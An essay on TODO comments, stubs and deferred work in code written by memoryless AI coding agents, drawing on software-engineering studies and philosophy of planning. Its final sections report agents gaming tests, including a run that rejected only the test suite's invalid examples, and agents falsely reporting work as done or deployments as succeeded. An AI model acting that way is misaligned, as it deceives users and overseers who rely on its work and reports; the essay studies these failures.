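# TODOs, stubs and "fix later" notes when the author is an AI agent without lasting memory

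## What a "fix later" note assumes about its author

A TODO comment is a note in source code, usually starting with TODO or FIXME, that records something missing or wrong. It doesn't affect how the program runs and is seen only by people and programs that read the code. Programmers write these comments for themselves and their colleagues. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to work on a software task over many steps. Coding agents now write TODO comments in the same form as people do, although they often have no memory of the work after a session ends.

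Here is a small function with such a comment:

```python
def fetch_prices(url):
    # TODO: handle timeouts
    response = requests.get(url)
    return response.json()
```

The function requests a list of prices from a server and returns it. If the server never responds, the function and the rest of the program may wait indefinitely. The author noticed this problem and deferred it. Deferral means leaving part of a task for later, whether or not anyone has agreed to do it.

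A stub defers more, because it is a function or file that exists in name but lacks its real content. In the programming language Rust, a programmer can write the built-in `todo!()` in place of a function's body. The code then passes the type checker, but halts with the message "not yet implemented" if the program ever reaches that point. Rust also has `unimplemented!()`, which halts the program in almost the same way. According to Rust's documentation page *Macro todo*, only `todo!()` signals to a reader that the programmer means to write the missing part later.

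### What the author counts on

"Handle timeouts" is two words. To act on them, someone has to know how many seconds to wait, whether to try again, and what the rest of the program should receive when no answer comes. Suppose the author also knows that the price server is slow just after midnight, and that repeated requests make it slower still. None of that is in the comment. A person can leave it out by counting on four things:

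1. The author will still be around, at work on this code or at least within reach of a question.
2. The author will remember the context, or enough of it to work out the rest.
3. The author will still feel responsible for the gap.
4. The author will meet a cue that brings the task to mind when there is time to do it.

Software projects' rules for TODO comments suggest some doubt about whether people come back to fix what they note. Under Khan Academy's style guides, programmers put their username after the word TODO, but this does not put them "on the hook" to follow through; the name marks the person who knows most about the problem. The style guide for LFE, a dialect of Lisp, has nearly the same rule. The name belongs to whoever has the best context, is almost always the author's own, and carries no commitment to fix anything. Under both rules, a reader can expect the named person to explain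 the problem but can't count on them to fix it.

Google's Python style guide, in the copy kept in the repository of the open-source browser project Chromium, now lists TODOs with a username as an old style to avoid in new code. Google prefers a link to a bug report, since people track bugs and add follow-up comments to them. A note about a future date must name a very specific date or event "that future code maintainers will comprehend". Chromium's *TODOs in code* also lists the username form as deprecated. A bug report puts the context in a record that anyone on the project can open, instead of leaving it in one person's head. People leave large projects too, and the record is still useful to a reader who has never met the author.

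The cue is the weakest of the four supports. In *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure* (2012), Parnin and Rugaber connect TODO comments with prospective memory, which people use to remember to buy milk on the way home. The brain stores an intended action together with a retrieval cue, then watches for the cue. A TODO comment records the action but supplies no cue, so Parnin and Rugaber write that there is "no impetus for viewing these reminders". Some programmers therefore leave a deliberate error in the code so that the program will not compile until they have dealt with it, but this also gets in the way of other work on the same code.

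Human memory for context is not very good either. Parnin and Rugaber report that programmers often need 15 to 30 minutes at the start of a longer working session to recover context before they resume coding. The "fix later" convention has therefore depended on an author who still remembers some of the context and can recall the rest with the help of a two-word note.

### What a coding agent keeps

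A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. In ordinary use the weights don't change, even over a week of work on one program, so anything the model needs to know about that program has to reach it as text. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles this text from standing instructions, the task, and the file contents and command output that accumulate during the work. The model uses the text to choose each step, up to a length limit called the context window. One continuous run is called a session. When it ends, the agent keeps only what it or the harness has stored elsewhere. The saved code still contains the TODO comment, but usually not the reasoning that led to it.

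*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes this as the usual way to build agents. The agent receives a task, works on it, answers and resets, losing whatever it learned on the way, including which sub-goals it abandoned. In the example, handling timeouts was one such sub-goal.

An agent can also forget details before a session ends. When the history of a long job nearly fills the context window, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. The blog post *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, warns that this summary can omit a detail the user still needs. An agent may therefore reread its own two-word comment a few hours after writing it and no longer have any record of the slow server at midnight.

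Many agents now have some persistent memory, meaning stored text from earlier sessions that the harness supplies or the agent can look up. In Claude Code, a typical case, every session begins with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Knowledge carries over through CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions that people write, and "auto memory", which holds notes the model writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. The harness loads both at the start of every conversation, though Anthropic notes that the model treats them as context, not enforced configuration. Some developers also have the agent keep a progress file for the next session. In all these arrangements the agent remembers by reading, so the next session knows about the midnight slowness if somebody wrote it down, later edits kept it, and the harness puts it in the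 context window.

Besides facts, the systems that Ding and colleagues call always-on agents may store ledgers of open commitments and trigger conditions for when to act, all without any change to the weights. A ledger entry with a trigger would supply the cue that Parnin and Rugaber found missing from TODO comments. But Ding and colleagues' survey also lists ways that stored text can go wrong. Condensing it can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, and an old note can override a fresh observation because nothing marks it as expired. Across the 435 works coded for the survey, researchers paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving such records than to governing them or recovering from bad ones.

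"The same agent" can mean the same model or an agent with the same notes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory inside the model, such as its weights and the temporary states it computes while running, from memory in external stores, such as text records and searchable indexes. Two sessions of one model share the weights, so they may well share habits and make similar guesses about what "handle timeouts" calls for. But the weights contain nothing about how the price server behaves after midnight, which a different model can learn from the first agent's notes. For this comment, then, a different model with the notes continues the author's work better than the same model without them.

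The next reader may also be a person, who can ask colleagues and may know things about the company that no file contains. But that person can question the agent as it was when it wrote the note only if someone saved the session and can reopen it.

The next session's responsibilities come from its instructions, so explaining them requires no theory of what a model can feel. If a user asks that session for a chart of the prices, adding the missing timeout isn't part of the job until somebody assigns it or the chart fails to load. An agent does have an advantage over a person in noticing cues. A single search command lists every TODO in a project, and an agent that opens the file reads the comment along with everything else, while a person might skim past it. But something still has to prompt the agent to run the search or open the file.

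### Debt, theory and plans

The best-known metaphor for postponed work in software is debt, which comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) described a financial program that a small team grew from a prototype, rewriting the older parts many times. He compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development "so long as it is paid ...", and until then every minute that programmers spend on not-quite-right code counts as interest.

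Programmers later took the debt metaphor as permission to write bad code now and good code afterwards. Cunningham rejected that reading in a 2009 video, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. He meant that programmers borrow when they release a program that reflects a partial understanding of the problem and learn from its use, and repay when they work what they learned back into the program. He also wanted them to write the code so that, when they came to rework it, "it's clear what you were thinking when you wrote it".

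Usage has since widened, and researchers now use "self-admitted technical debt" (SATD) for any shortcut in software that its author acknowledges in writing, usually in a comment. The missing timeout counts as SATD, though it hardly qualifies as debt by Cunningham's stricter standard, since the author already understood the problem and skipped the work. At WyCash, the people who took on the debt also did the extra work it caused later, and each of them kept a general knowledge of the whole program. A coding agent that defers the timeout finishes its task sooner, but its session ends before the shortcut causes extra work, which falls to whoever works on the code next. Anything the agent learned about the server is also lost unless it wrote it down.

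The next reader lacks what the computer scientist Peter Naur called a "theory" of the program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur argued that this theory, held in the programmers' minds, is the main product of programming, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say how each part relates to the outside world, why it is the way it is, and how best to fit in an unforeseen change.

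His main example is a compiler that group A had written well and group B set out to extend. Group B had the full annotated code, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases B proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have wrecked the compiler's structure. Members of A saw the problems at once and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over B's compiler without help from A. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

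Naur says that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He calls reviving the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but a few lines later he says only that revival is costly at best and that the new theory may not match the old text. He would rather let the new team discard the text and solve the problem afresh. He expects the need for revival to be rare, because new programmers nearly always have some contact with the old ones. Coding agents without persistent memory face it all the time, because each session starts from the text with nobody from the earlier team to ask.

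How much follows from this depends on whether the missing knowledge could have been written down. Naur held that it could not. He argued that a theory rests on seeing similarities between situations, and that no list of criteria captures these, just as none captures what makes two faces or two tunes alike. His evidence is two cases that he knew at first hand or heard about from people who did, which shows that good documentation can fail but not that it must. Language models also recognise many similarities that nobody has spelled out as rules, so they may recover more from a text than Naur would have expected. *AI Coding Agents Can Debug Complex Systems but Forget Everything Between Sessions* reports an observation of this sort by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who saw in the logs of coding agents that they formed hypotheses about a program, tested them against the files and corrected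 them. This looks a good deal like building a theory, but the next session began again from nothing. If that is right, reviving a program's theory has become easy and frequent, and every session carries the risk Naur named, that the new theory will conflict with the old text.

Not every handoff needs a theory. For the timeout, two sentences about the server would give the next reader most of the necessary context. Authors leave such sentences out partly because terse notes are enough for people who already know the rest, as in another of Naur's cases. The specialists who diagnosed faults in a large industrial monitoring system had worked closely on it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them.

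The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning describes what the author of a TODO comment is doing when the convention works. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. He illustrates this in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) with his own plan to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. The plan leaves him to decide later when to leave the hotel and how to get to the airport, but it already rules out some answers. He can't take an afternoon limousine, for example, because he is also meeting a friend that afternoon. People plan this way because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. The planner must fill in the details as the time approaches, must normally act on seeing that the moment has come, and should not reopen the whole question without cause.

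"TODO: handle timeouts" reads naturally as part of a plan that leaves details for later, here the number of seconds, much as a traveler might leave open how to get to the airport. The planner's own lasting intention carries such a plan forward. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) writes of deciding now what to do later, "I do not think my intention will simply reach its ghostly hand over time". Instead, the intention persists, shapes thought and action in the meantime, and becomes an updated intention when the time comes. He also doubts that an earlier and a later self could strike a bargain, because the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one breaks it. An agent without lasting memory keeps no such intention after its session ends, so the comment has to carry the plan forward.

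Philosophers disagree about how far, if at all, a person's earlier plans bind her. Brian Hedden holds that the norms of rationality concern only what someone believes and wants at a single moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one norm that applies across time, which is to fill in the details of one's own partial plans. A new session without memory seems to fall outside even that norm, since it has no plan of its own about timeouts to fill in. It has only a two-word note in a file, which is some evidence that an earlier author thought timeouts worth attention.

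## Who comes back to a TODO comment

People who can remember their work also leave TODOs undone, sometimes for years. In an early study, Storey, Ryall and colleagues (2008) surveyed professional developers, analyzed open-source code and conducted interviews to find out how programmers use these comments to track their own tasks and their team's. Ryall's (2008) master's thesis, *Reminding and Refinding*, reports at length on research using the same three methods and adds two studies of developers who tried a new tool for tagging places in code.

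### Comments as reminders

Ryall recruited for the survey through a blog that reached users of the Eclipse programming environment, and 81 developers replied. Of the 79 who answered a question about keywords, 77 used TODO and 34 used FIXME. Ryall then counted such comments in ten established Eclipse projects and found between 4 and 515 per project. Eclipse had inserted some of them itself, since it can add a TODO for the programmer to replace when it generates code from a template. In one charting project, 92 of the 169 comments came from this feature rather than from any programmer's intention.

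The interviews covered four developers from three of the projects and lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. The developers used TODO comments mainly for small jobs they expected to do within hours or days, such as a subtask of the current feature or an unlikely error that the code would eventually have to handle. Writing the comment let them carry on with what they were doing. One team cleaned up its TODOs before submitting code to the shared repository. For jobs this small, the convention works much as its users expect, because the author is still there and remembers the job.

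Comments that stayed in the code for longer were revisited less often. One developer said that everybody on his team wrote such comments and then didn't look back at them: "None of them actually remind us". Another left himself questions about whether to reorganise a piece of code. He meant to revisit them if he had time later, but said with a laugh that "you never have time".

All four said they could easily find a comment again because they knew the code and had a particular task in mind when they went looking. But they had no cue to look, a problem that Parnin and Rugaber described. Ryall concludes that TODO comments often fail to remind developers of their tasks. A handful of interviews can show that this happens, but not how often.

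### How many comments people remove

Researchers have used version histories, the records that projects keep of every change to their code, to measure how much self-admitted technical debt (SATD) developers remove. Potdar and Shihab, who introduced the term in 2014, searched the comments of large open-source projects, including Eclipse and the Apache web server. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Potdar and Shihab found SATD in 2.4% to 31% of source files, and that developers later removed 26.3% to 63.5% of it. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (Melin, Eisty and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for a higher removal range, 39.9% to 74.6% in three projects. By either account, at least a quarter of the SATD remained.

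In *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2017), Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues studied who removes these comments, and how quickly, in five open-source projects. Developers removed most of the comments, between 40.5% and 90.6% depending on the project, according to figures reported by Melin and colleagues. Comments were mostly removed by the people who had written them. The median lifetime ranged from about 18 to 172 days across projects. The mean ranged from 82 to 613 days, because a few comments that last for years raise the mean but barely change the median. Both measures leave out comments that are still in the code, since those have no removal date.

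These results fit an author who stays with the code, remembers the gap and closes it, though the fit varies by project. Drawing on Maldonado's study and one other, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, put the share of comments that their own authors remove at 25% to 72%.

Version histories show who removed a comment but not why. *Do practitioners intentionally self-fix Technical Debt and why?* (Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou, 2021) surveyed contributors to 17 well-known Java and Python projects about why they fix their own technical debt, whether or not a comment had admitted it. Almost half of the 181 people who gave valid answers said they do so regularly. Asked for reasons in their own words, they most often mentioned a sense of responsibility ("I feel ownership over the code", one wrote) and the wish to avoid higher costs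 later, each given by about one in five.

Developers who had been on a project longer were also more likely to say that they repaid their own debt at least when it was essential (93% of those with five or more years, against 79% of those who had joined within the past year). The survey probably overstates how often developers repay debt, since only 2.4% of the 7,638 people Tan and colleagues invited replied, and people who care about repaying debt had more reason to do so. Still, the answers support the assumption that authors feel responsible for the gaps they leave, and they link that feeling to long involvement with one body of code. A coding agent without persistent memory lacks that involvement because it begins every session as a newcomer.

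Self-admitted technical debt (SATD) lasts longer in scientific software. Melin and colleagues used a trained classifier to find 18,953 SATD comments in nine scientific repositories. Developers eventually removed an average of 37.8% of the comments per repository, with rates ranging from 15.0% to 58.6%. For removed comments, the median lifetime averaged 279 days across the repositories, and the mean lifetime averaged 690 days.

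Melin and colleagues contrast this with the faster removal that Maldonado and colleagues found elsewhere, and suggest that pressure to publish results and changing scientific requirements may explain the difference. The contrast holds for the averages, but three of the nine repositories have medians within Maldonado's range. Melin and colleagues also found that repositories with more code per contributor removed a smaller share of their SATD comments, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Nine repositories is a small sample, but this is the direction one would expect if removing a comment depends on someone who knows the code coming across it.

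### Removal without repair

A comment can disappear without anyone fixing the problem it describes. Zampetti and colleagues took Maldonado's data and looked at what happened to the code when each comment went. They kept only comments that belonged to a particular method, which is a function inside a class, the larger unit that groups related functions in Java. That left 1,691 removals. They report that between 20% and 50% of comments vanished by accident, because a developer deleted the whole class or method. Their counts for each project, with class and method deletions added together, give a somewhat wider spread:

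| Project | Comments removed | Class or method deleted | Method left unchanged | Method changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 638 | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Gerrit | 71 | 32% | 4% | 63% |
| Hadoop | 237 | 43% | 5% | 51% |
| Log4j | 63 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| Tomcat | 682 | 60% | 7% | 33% |

Somebody changed the method in fewer than half of the 1,691 cases, and even then the change did not always address the comment.

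Developers sometimes delete code deliberately to resolve a TODO. In Camel, a comment flagged certain lookup methods for possible removal, and a developer later removed them and said so. Developers may also have good reason to remove a TODO without changing the method. In Gerrit, a developer deleted a comment about finding a better way to sort some items after deciding that the existing order was reasonable. In Tomcat, a developer removed a TODO about asynchronous processing with the message "Remove completed TODOs", and the history suggests that an earlier change had already done the work. The comment would have misled anyone who read it between those two changes.

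Developers seldom record that they have dealt with a TODO. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, has a short message describing it. Zampetti and colleagues compared these messages with the text of the removed comments and read the 148 closest matches by hand. In 131 of them, about 8% of all removals, the message acknowledged the comment directly or indirectly. They could link fewer than 5% of the commits to a bug fix, although developers surveyed by Maldonado and colleagues had named bug fixing as one of the two main occasions for removing self-admitted technical debt (SATD). However, only 14 developers answered that survey, and many commit messages are too short to show why a comment was removed.

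For *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (2024), Wang, Gao and colleagues traced 2,863 TODO comments from 53 popular Java repositories and inspected each removal by hand to see whether the task had been done. Developers had resolved 14.5% of the comments. They had removed about 18% in total, including those they deleted without doing the work.

This is far below the removal rates that Maldonado and colleagues found, partly because the methods differed. Wang and colleagues looked only for the keyword TODO and matched comments by their exact text and file name, so they missed comments in renamed files. Their data end in December 2022, so the most recent comments had had little time to disappear. Even with a generous allowance for both, the figures fit an observation that Wang and colleagues quote from Storey and colleagues, that many TODOs "remain hidden in the code for years".

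People who return to flagged code tend to treat the job as routine. Yoshimoto and colleagues examined 5,175 removals of SATD in eight Java projects and found that only 3.4% of the commits added a test aimed at the problem. In one case, from the Java database library Hibernate, an odd-looking piece of code was necessary, according to a comment, because another function altered a list as a side effect. A developer later tidied the code and deleted the comment without adding a test, and the change introduced a bug. The comment had recorded why the code looked odd, which is the kind of knowledge that Naur placed in the programmer's theory of the program.

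More tests would not necessarily have reduced bugs overall. Up to 180 days after the removal, methods had nearly the same rate of new bugs whether or not the commit had changed the tests. Over the whole history, bugs appeared slightly more often where developers had added tests, at 6.3% against 4.4%. Yoshimoto and colleagues think developers may mostly write tests for the hardest code, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a test would have done for Hibernate.

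### What makes a TODO comment good

Wang and colleagues needed a standard for TODO comments before they could test whether well-written ones fare better. They read 33 research papers, most of which barely covered the subject, and then collected advice from programmers' websites. The usual advice was to use a fixed format, describe the context clearly and name a task that someone can act on. Many real comments name no task, so Wang and colleagues judged those that do separately from those that only point to a problem. They counted a comment with a task as good if it made clear what to do and how, and a comment that only pointed to a problem as good if it described what was happening and conveyed what needed attention.

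Two of the researchers each spent about 50 hours sorting the 2,863 comments, and a third settled their disagreements. Ten experienced engineers then judged a sample of 50 and agreed with the labels about three-quarters of the time, so the standard is usable but partly subjective. By this standard, 47% of the comments were poor, including 40% of those that described a task and 57% of those that only pointed to a problem. The worst include "TODO ewwww" and "TODO: do something else with this anyway". A good one is "TODO: Refactor this function to reduce its complexity", which includes both the problem and the task.

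"TODO: handle timeouts" would be a borderline case. It has a verb and an object, so it is more informative than the many comments that contain only "implement" or "fix me", but it leaves out how to do the job.

Good comments that asked for work took 120 days on average from writing to resolution, and poor ones took 271. For comments that only pointed to a problem, the averages were 77 and 199 days. Quality made much less difference to whether anyone resolved a comment at all. Developers resolved 15.7% of the good comments and 13.2% of the poor ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues write that developers are more inclined to resolve high-quality TODOs, but their own test does not support that claim.

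Wording may not explain the gap in speed either. A programmer who knows exactly what remains can both write a clear comment and finish the job quickly, and clear comments may describe easier jobs. But wording does seem to affect whether developers do the work before deleting the comment. Of the comments that disappeared, developers had deleted 29% of the poor ones without doing the work, compared with 6% of the good ones. Someone who finds "TODO: fix that" a year later can't tell what "that" was, and may reasonably decide the comment is clutter.

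A more detailed TODO comment helps whoever comes back to it, though there is little sign that it makes anyone come back. Good writing can replace the author's memory of the context, but a "fix later" note also depends on three things that writing doesn't supply: the author staying on the project, someone feeling responsible for the fix, and a cue to return to it.

### From a name to a bug number

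One older way to make up for a thin comment was to name someone to ask. In Ryall's survey, 36 of the 70 developers who answered a question about extra details said they put their name or initials in such comments, and 31 said they added a bug number. Initials helped developers find their own comments, since Eclipse could filter its task list by them. They were less useful to everyone else, and one developer said in an interview that he sometimes wasn't sure whose initials he was looking at.

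The LFE style guide addresses that difficulty in its *Attention Required* rule, under which comments that need attention should include a username or full email address, not just initials. If a bug report exists, its address goes on a line below. One example, which names Bob, is a note to remove some code after release 1.7 or before a date in November 2012, so a reader can at least tell when the task is due.

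Chromium now prefers bug numbers to usernames in TODO comments. Its preferred form puts the bug number in the parentheses after TODO, where the username used to go, and Chromium tells programmers to use the bug for context. The second choice puts the number after the colon. Chromium's page says this form matches Google's style guide, but few people working on Chrome have adopted it. The username form is last and is now deprecated.

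A bug report makes up for more of the convention's weaknesses than a well-written comment does. Besides preserving the context, it gives the team a task to assign and appears in the lists people go through when they plan their work. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt and Comments' Polarity*, Cassee, Zampetti and colleagues (2022) found that half of the developers they surveyed would rather discuss SATD in an issue tracker, where bug reports are stored, than in source code. They also found that open-source developers mark high-priority SATD with bug numbers.

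The drawback of requiring a bug report for every TODO is the extra effort. The developers Ryall interviewed wrote TODOs largely because a bug report seemed too much trouble for a small job. On one project, where every code change had to belong to a bug report, the developers still left the report numbers out of their comments because they found that the numbers cluttered the code. Another developer had stopped adding bug numbers because they piled up in the busiest parts of the program. Programmers who have to file a report for every TODO may file more reports, or they may stop writing down the small flaws they notice.

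Important issues can get lost in a tracker too. Ryall cites interviews with eleven people from the Eclipse, Mozilla and Rational projects, ten of whom worried about losing track of important bugs because so many came in. Most admissions of technical debt in comments also never reach a tracker in a recognisable form. Melin and colleagues tried to follow each such comment through its commit and pull request to an issue that also admitted a debt, and succeeded for 74 of 18,953, or 0.4%. Their method would miss an issue that described the same flaw in neutral words, so the true share is probably higher, but more than half of the comments had no counterpart even in a commit message.

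An author who includes a bug number may also be tempted to write nothing else. Wang and colleagues rate link-only comments as poor because the reader has to go elsewhere to learn what the task is, and because people delete, merge and move bug reports. One of their examples of a bad TODO has a bug number in parentheses followed only by "enable". It follows the format Chromium recommends, but a reader without access to the report would learn almost nothing from it.

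### A flaw described, with nobody due back

Most of this research treats an old TODO as a task that somebody failed to do. But in 2025 the software engineer Sophie Alpert argued that a TODO can be worth having as a description of a known flaw, even if nobody ever acts on it.

Some of the developers in Ryall's thesis already used their comments this way. In one of the later studies, Ryall and another researcher sorted the comments in a visualisation program into tasks and information, then checked a sample with the lead developer. He moved several from tasks to information. They read like tasks, but he didn't expect to return to them and had left them for whoever might need to change the code there. A developer on another project said that a comment marked REVISIT stays in the code indefinitely unless somebody reviews it soon, but that it can still help to explain, much later, why the code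 misbehaves. A third admitted that many of his project's TODOs were out of date, but he had more respect for colleagues who marked incomplete work with a TODO than for those who submitted it without one.

Suppose the program in the running example freezes two years after its author has left. A colleague who opens `fetch_prices` and reads "TODO: handle timeouts" learns that the author knew about the gap, and can stop wondering whether the missing timeout was deliberate. The comment is useful even though the author is gone and may no longer feel responsible for the code. It also doesn't need a cue to bring the author back, because the fault led the colleague to the right place. Used this way, a TODO doesn't depend on three of the four assumptions.

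The wording of such a comment determines whether it also works without the author's memory. The colleague knows that a timeout is missing but not that the server is slow after midnight, and with the author gone there is nobody to ask. The developer of the visualisation program could recall what some of his comments were about from their tags alone because he had written them. A description meant for strangers has to include the context, so a comment used in Alpert's way has to be written more fully than a reminder.

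It also requires the comment to stay true. If somebody fixes the flaw elsewhere, as happened with Tomcat's asynchronous processing, the description becomes false and wastes readers' time. Ryall mentions an earlier study of the operating system FreeBSD that found at least 62 bug reports about incorrect or confusing comments. Somebody who finishes a task at least has a reason to delete the comment about it, but no similar event prompts anyone to delete a description that nobody intends to act on.

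The word TODO can mislead readers because it marks a comment as a task whether or not the author has one in mind. Ryall found that whether a comment was a task or a piece of information depended on whether the developer meant to return to it, which the text often doesn't reveal. Even two researchers who had sorted such comments before, and knew how easily they could misclassify them, needed the developer to tell them which ones were tasks.

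## Placeholders in code written by language models

When a language model leaves out code, it often marks the gap with a placeholder, which is text standing in for what it omitted. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to add the missing timeout to `fetch_prices` and gets this answer:

```python
def fetch_prices(url):
    response = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
    # ... rest of the function stays the same ...
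```

This reply is reasonable in a chat, because the user still has the missing line and can keep it. But if a program copies the reply into the file, the line that returned the prices disappears and the function returns nothing. Unlike a TODO comment, which depends on somebody coming back later, this placeholder depends on the reader filling the gap immediately.

### "Rest of the code here"

In late 2023, users of OpenAI's GPT-4 complained that the model had become lazy. They asked for complete programs and got outlines with comments such as "rest of the code here". In early December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints through ChatGPT's account on X, writing that it had not updated the model since November 11, had not intended the change, and was looking into a fix. On January 25, 2024, it released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which it said would complete tasks such as code generation more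 thoroughly and was meant to reduce "laziness". The announcement did not include figures on how often either version left code out.

Paul Gauthier develops Aider, an open-source tool that writes a model's edits straight into files, so he had a practical reason to measure the problem. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* (2023) describes his test of 89 tasks, in each of which the model must turn a method of a large Python class into a separate function. The tasks take little thought but a lot of copying, so abbreviation shows up quickly.

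GPT-4 Turbo solved 20% of the tasks when it had to write its edits as blocks of text to find and replace, and it left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. Gauthier then had the same model write unified diffs, a standard format that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. It solved 61% of the tasks and left placeholders in four. The model solved about 36 more tasks, but the number with placeholders fell by only eight, so most of the improvement came from something else. Still, the amount of code the model left out depended on the format the harness required, so it is hard to give a single rate for a model. Gauthier also tested OpenAI's January version with unified diffs, and it did worse than the version it was supposed to improve on.

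Omissions also become more common as the code gets longer. *LLMigrate* (2025) presents a tool for translating parts of the Linux kernel from C into Rust, and measures how often GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, skipped or replaced a substantial block of code. This happened in 1.67% of translations of segments under 200 lines, and in 47.4% at about 700 lines. The tool therefore splits the code into single functions, has the model translate each separately, and reassembles the results.

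Some researchers began using prompts that forbid placeholders. To collect both correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems, *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) had models answer in roles such as a "tired" or "incompetent" programmer, but the prompt still demanded complete code. It ruled out TODO comments, functions that only raise a "not implemented" error, and functions that contain only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. The researchers evidently expected placeholders, but the prompt doesn't show how many the models would have written without the ban.

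### Unfinished work on very long tasks

Language models were still leaving placeholders in code in 2026. *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the code for whole repositories, found that they often delivered unfinished core modules or placeholder code that does nothing. In one case, the model left out a required function, `directory_to_markdown`. A missing function is harder to notice than a stub because a search for TODO comments won't find it.

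In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how agents fail at very long tasks. Their 20 tasks include building a C compiler and rewriting Kubernetes (a large system for running software across many machines) in another language. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. The agents had 2 to 10 hours and were not told the limit.

In their main experiment, Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of five harnesses and nine models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7). They ran each combination five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the figures apply to agents from mid-2026 at the latest.

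To find out why agents failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks. These cannot all come from the main experiment, which had only 650 runs on ten tasks. They set aside 141 runs that had crashed before the agent did anything and 79 whose cause was unclear, and sorted the remaining 526 into five classes:

| Class | What it covers | Failures | Share |
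|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | Code that doesn't build, uses a wrong algorithm or has functions left as TODOs | 219 | 41.6% |
| Timeout | The agent was still working when time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | The agent tried to trick the tests instead of doing the task | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent stopped before finishing | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | The agent tested its work, but not well enough | 21 | 4.0% |

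The largest class, at 41.6%, includes both functions left as TODOs and ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show how many runs had unfinished functions. GPT-5.5 used a finer label, "incomplete implementation", before the final sorting, but Desai and colleagues give totals only for the five classes. The figure for early stopping may be too low because implementation failure took priority over premature termination when a run fitted several classes. An agent that stopped early and also left broken code could therefore be counted under implementation failure. Early stopping was most common for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, where it made up 15% of failures.

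Not every early stop was abandoned work. Desai and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a C compiler and submitted it as final when it passed 778 of 780 visible tests. The scoring was all or nothing, so the run earned no credit. A human team might have released that compiler with a note about the two known faults.

Some work is left unfinished because the agent ran out of time, not because it deferred anything. One GLM 5.1 run, on a tool that helps editors analyze Java code, ended with several functions barely implemented and 42.8% of the main tests passing. The harness stopped the agent while it was still working, and the agent had no way of knowing that it should spend its last minutes writing a note.

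Reward hacking was twice as common as early stopping among these failures, and it can hide a gap that a stub would have shown. One task began with a partly built interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. The interpreter had a stub where it should have checked whether a program was valid. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced this stub with code that recognised the invalid examples in the test suite and rejected only those. The replacement looked like a finished function, so an agent that leaves few stubs has not necessarily finished its work. The scoring system caught this reward hack and every other one that the audit identified in the 1,300 runs.

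No run passed when the Terminus 2 harness compacted its history into a summary (0 of 71), compared with 8.9% of runs without compaction. Long and difficult runs are more likely to need a summary, so the comparison can't show that agents failed because the summary left out something they needed.

### Saying that the work is done

In 524 of the 526 failures, GPT-5.5 also flagged a weakness in how the agent had checked its own work. An agent that hasn't checked its work properly may report it as complete, and then nobody has a reason to look for what is missing.

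In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted 16,118 of these episodes from the logs. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

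Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. Agents said that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't, or that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded when they had failed. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file did not exist.

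The percentage is a share of the problems that developers complained about. Some sessions had several problems and many had none, so it isn't the share of sessions with a false report. It also includes work that the agent had finished but got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often agents leave stubs. Tang and colleagues could not count false claims that developers missed or corrected without comment.

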